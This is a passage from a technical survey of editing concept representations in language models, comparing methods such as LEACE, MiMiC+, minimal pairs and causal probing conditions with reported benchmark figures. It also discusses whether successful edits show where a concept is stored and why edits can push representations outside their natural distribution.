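| Originals plus LEACE texts | 13.0 | 86.6% |
| Originals plus MiMiC texts | 12.1 | 86.1% |
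| Originals plus MiMiC+ texts | 10.6 | 85.8% |

*MiMiC+* pushes the vectors further along the difference in means. It reduced the gap most and was the only edit that did better than deleting gender markers. But its texts were the least like counterfactuals. They contained superfluous pronouns and new stereotypes, and often had a different sentence structure. So the fact that an edit helps train a fairer classifier is poor evidence that it produces counterfactuals.

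### Balancing the data and conditioning on attributes

Balancing the data, as suggested earlier for dialect and sentiment, also works here. If half of each class has $Y = 1$, the difference in means is $(1, 0)$, and adding it gives the right counterfactual for every input. But balancing requires labels for $Y$, and it becomes impractical with many attributes. Ten binary attributes divide each class into 1,024 groups, many of which will be empty.

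We can also keep all the data as they are and compute the difference in means separately for each value of $Y$, which allows the shift to differ between groups if the concept affects them differently. In the example, the difference is $(1, 0)$ both among nurses and among everyone else. This method gives the wrong answer if $Y$ is a consequence of the concept and we want to include that consequence.

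Conditioning is also sensitive to errors in the labels. Suppose we observe $Y$ through a label that is right 90% of the time, whatever the gender. Among biographies labelled "not a nurse", about 31% of the women are in fact nurses, but only 3% of the men. The difference in means within this group still moves the profession coordinate by 0.28, as does the difference within the group labelled "nurse". Conditioning on a label that is 90% accurate therefore removes only about half of the unwanted 0.6.

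Other methods are designed to preserve chosen attributes during the edit. *CausaLM* (2020) intervenes on a language model's representation to remove one set of concepts while preserving another, and SPLINCE does something similar with an affine map. Both require us to choose the attributes in advance, so they don't protect an attribute that nobody thought of.

### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* consists of two texts that differ only in the concept. Because everything else is the same, we don't need labels for the other attributes. In the example, the two representations in every pair differ by exactly $(1, 0)$. Pairs also let us check whether this difference is the same for all texts, which we can't tell from class means.

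Counterfactual texts can be hard to write. We can turn "he is a teacher" into "she is a teacher", but a biography of the first woman to win some prize may have no plausible male version. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) give this kind of implausibility as a reason to edit representations instead. Pairs of texts built from simple templates avoid the problem, but a shift estimated from them may not suit longer natural texts.

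*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes using pairs to restrict where an edit may act. The method subtracts the two representations in each pair and uses PCA to find the few directions, $u_1, \dots, u_k$, that account for most of the differences. Steering maps, including the affine maps of LinEAS, may then change only the part of a representation that lies in the subspace these directions span, leaving the perpendicular part unchanged.

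That doesn't guarantee that other attributes stay the same. Suppose $Z$ adds $(1, 0)$ to the representation and $Y$ adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. Pairs that differ only in $Z$ are $(1, 0)$ apart, so the subspace is the horizontal axis. A text with $Z = 0$ and $Y = 1$ is at $(0.6, 0.8)$, and adding $(1, 0)$ moves it to its counterfactual, $(1.6, 0.8)$. Setting the horizontal coordinate to 1, its value for a text with $Z = 1$ and $Y = 0$, instead gives $(1, 0.8)$. This is wrong because the horizontal coordinate also contains part of $Y$, which the fixed value overwrites.

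Sood checks for such mixing by testing whether a few directions explain the differences, whether those directions are stable across two halves of the pairs, whether they track the concept, and whether they also track length, sentiment or topic. If the checks fail, the method reports that the model has no clean subspace for the concept. Even if they pass, Sood claims only to measure the effect of moving along a coordinate in one encoder, not the effect of the human concept.

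### What a concept subspace must satisfy

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines more precisely what it means for a subspace to hold a concept. It splits each representation into a component inside the subspace and a component perpendicular to it. The obvious test, checking whether the perpendicular component still reveals the concept, fails when the concept is correlated with something else.

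They illustrate this with a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One coordinate records number, and the other records which verb it is. If we delete the number coordinate, we can still tell the number from the verb. The mutual information stays at its original value of 0.88 bits, even though we deleted the right coordinate. We would have to delete the verb as well to bring it to zero.

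Guerner and colleagues therefore break the correlation before measuring anything. They combine the concept component of one text with the perpendicular component of another, drawn independently, and compute the model's next-word predictions from the mixture. With this distribution they state four conditions. They tested how far a subspace found with LEACE meets them, on a scale where 1 is ideal:

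| Condition | Requirement | English verb number, GPT-2 large | English verb number, Llama 2 | Mean, all concepts and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The perpendicular component says nothing about the concept | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | The concept component says everything about it | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Containment | The concept component says nothing else about the next word | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
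| Stability | The perpendicular component keeps everything else | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.83 |

The subspaces have only one dimension, and on average they hold about half of the information about the concept along with some unrelated information. This could be because the correlations distorted LEACE's results or because the models do not encode the concepts linearly, but Guerner and colleagues could not tell which.

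They also used the subspaces to change a model's output. To make the next verb plural, they kept the perpendicular component of the current text's representation, inserted concept components from many plural contexts, and averaged the predictions. For English verb number, both models then chose the requested form almost as reliably as they had chosen the correct form without an edit. The method failed for grammatical gender in a small French model. The success with English verbs shows that an edit can control a concept even when the subspace only partly satisfies the conditions.

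### Comparing edits with rewritten texts

A more direct test compares an edit with a real minimal pair. The CEBaB benchmark contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service. If an edited representation behaves like a counterfactual, the edit should change a sentiment classifier's output in the same way as the rewrite does.

Guerner and colleagues ran this test with LEACE and with their own method, which replaces the concept component. The table gives the results for ratings from one to five stars. The direction error is 0 if the predicted and actual changes point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The distance error also depends on how large the changes are.

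| Classifier | Direction: LEACE | Direction: replacement | Direction: best other method | Distance: LEACE | Distance: replacement | Distance: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

On BERT and RoBERTa, replacing the component predicts the effect of rewriting a review better than erasing it does, but the agreement is still weak. On GPT-2, the predicted direction is essentially unrelated to the true one. Erasure was unlikely to do well, since it removes an opinion instead of reversing it. The results for replacement are more troubling, because replacement is meant to simulate the change the human editors made.

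Agreement in this test would not prove that the edited vector equals the vector of the rewritten review. A classifier's output depends on only a few features of its input, so quite different vectors can give the same output.

### What a changed output proves

Researchers often conclude that an edit changed a concept because the model's behaviour changed as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much such a result shows about where a model stores a concept. They repeated an inference-time intervention experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using questions from TruthfulQA. The method trains a probe on each head, selects the heads that best separate true from false answers, and shifts their activations along the difference in means.

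At first the evidence looked strong. Shifting the 16 heads with the best probes made answers more truthful while keeping them informative, and worked much better than shifting 16 random heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ over 16 random selections). Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference in means with the best edit they could find by training, which adds a learned vector at each selected head, with a strength that depends on the representation. Applied to the same 16 heads, this edit was about as effective as fine-tuning across all heads.

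But trained edits at random heads were often just as good. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and a trained edit matched the fine-tuned model at five of them. None of the five had high probe accuracy. If editing any of several unrelated places can make a model truthful, success at one of them doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

The result covers one model and one behaviour, and a trained edit has more freedom than one computed from class statistics. Edits using the difference in means did work better on the probed heads, which could count against the result. Wang and Veitch reply that the probes and the edit use the same activations, so heads with poor probes also get noisy steering vectors. The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they might matter for the model's knowledge but not for the text it generates.

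The right output is therefore not enough to make an edited representation a counterfactual. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how an edit can produce that output through the wrong mechanism. Suppose the representations of a class fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. Such a vector can activate parts of the network that natural inputs never use, and these may happen to give the expected answer. They may also change behaviour in ways that appear only on other inputs.

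Grant and colleagues found that common edits, including edits along a difference in means that reliably change behaviour, move representations outside their natural distribution. This isn't always harmful. If the next layer multiplies the representation by a matrix that sends the deviation to zero, the deviation has no effect on that layer's output. But whether a deviation is harmless depends on the later computation, so it can't be judged from the size of the edit.

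Side effects of an edit are hard to see in generated text because two runs of the same model differ by chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) removes this chance variation by inferring random noise consistent with the original text and reusing it in the edited model. The result is what the text would have been if the edited model had generated it with the same random choices. In tests with GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, edits aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.
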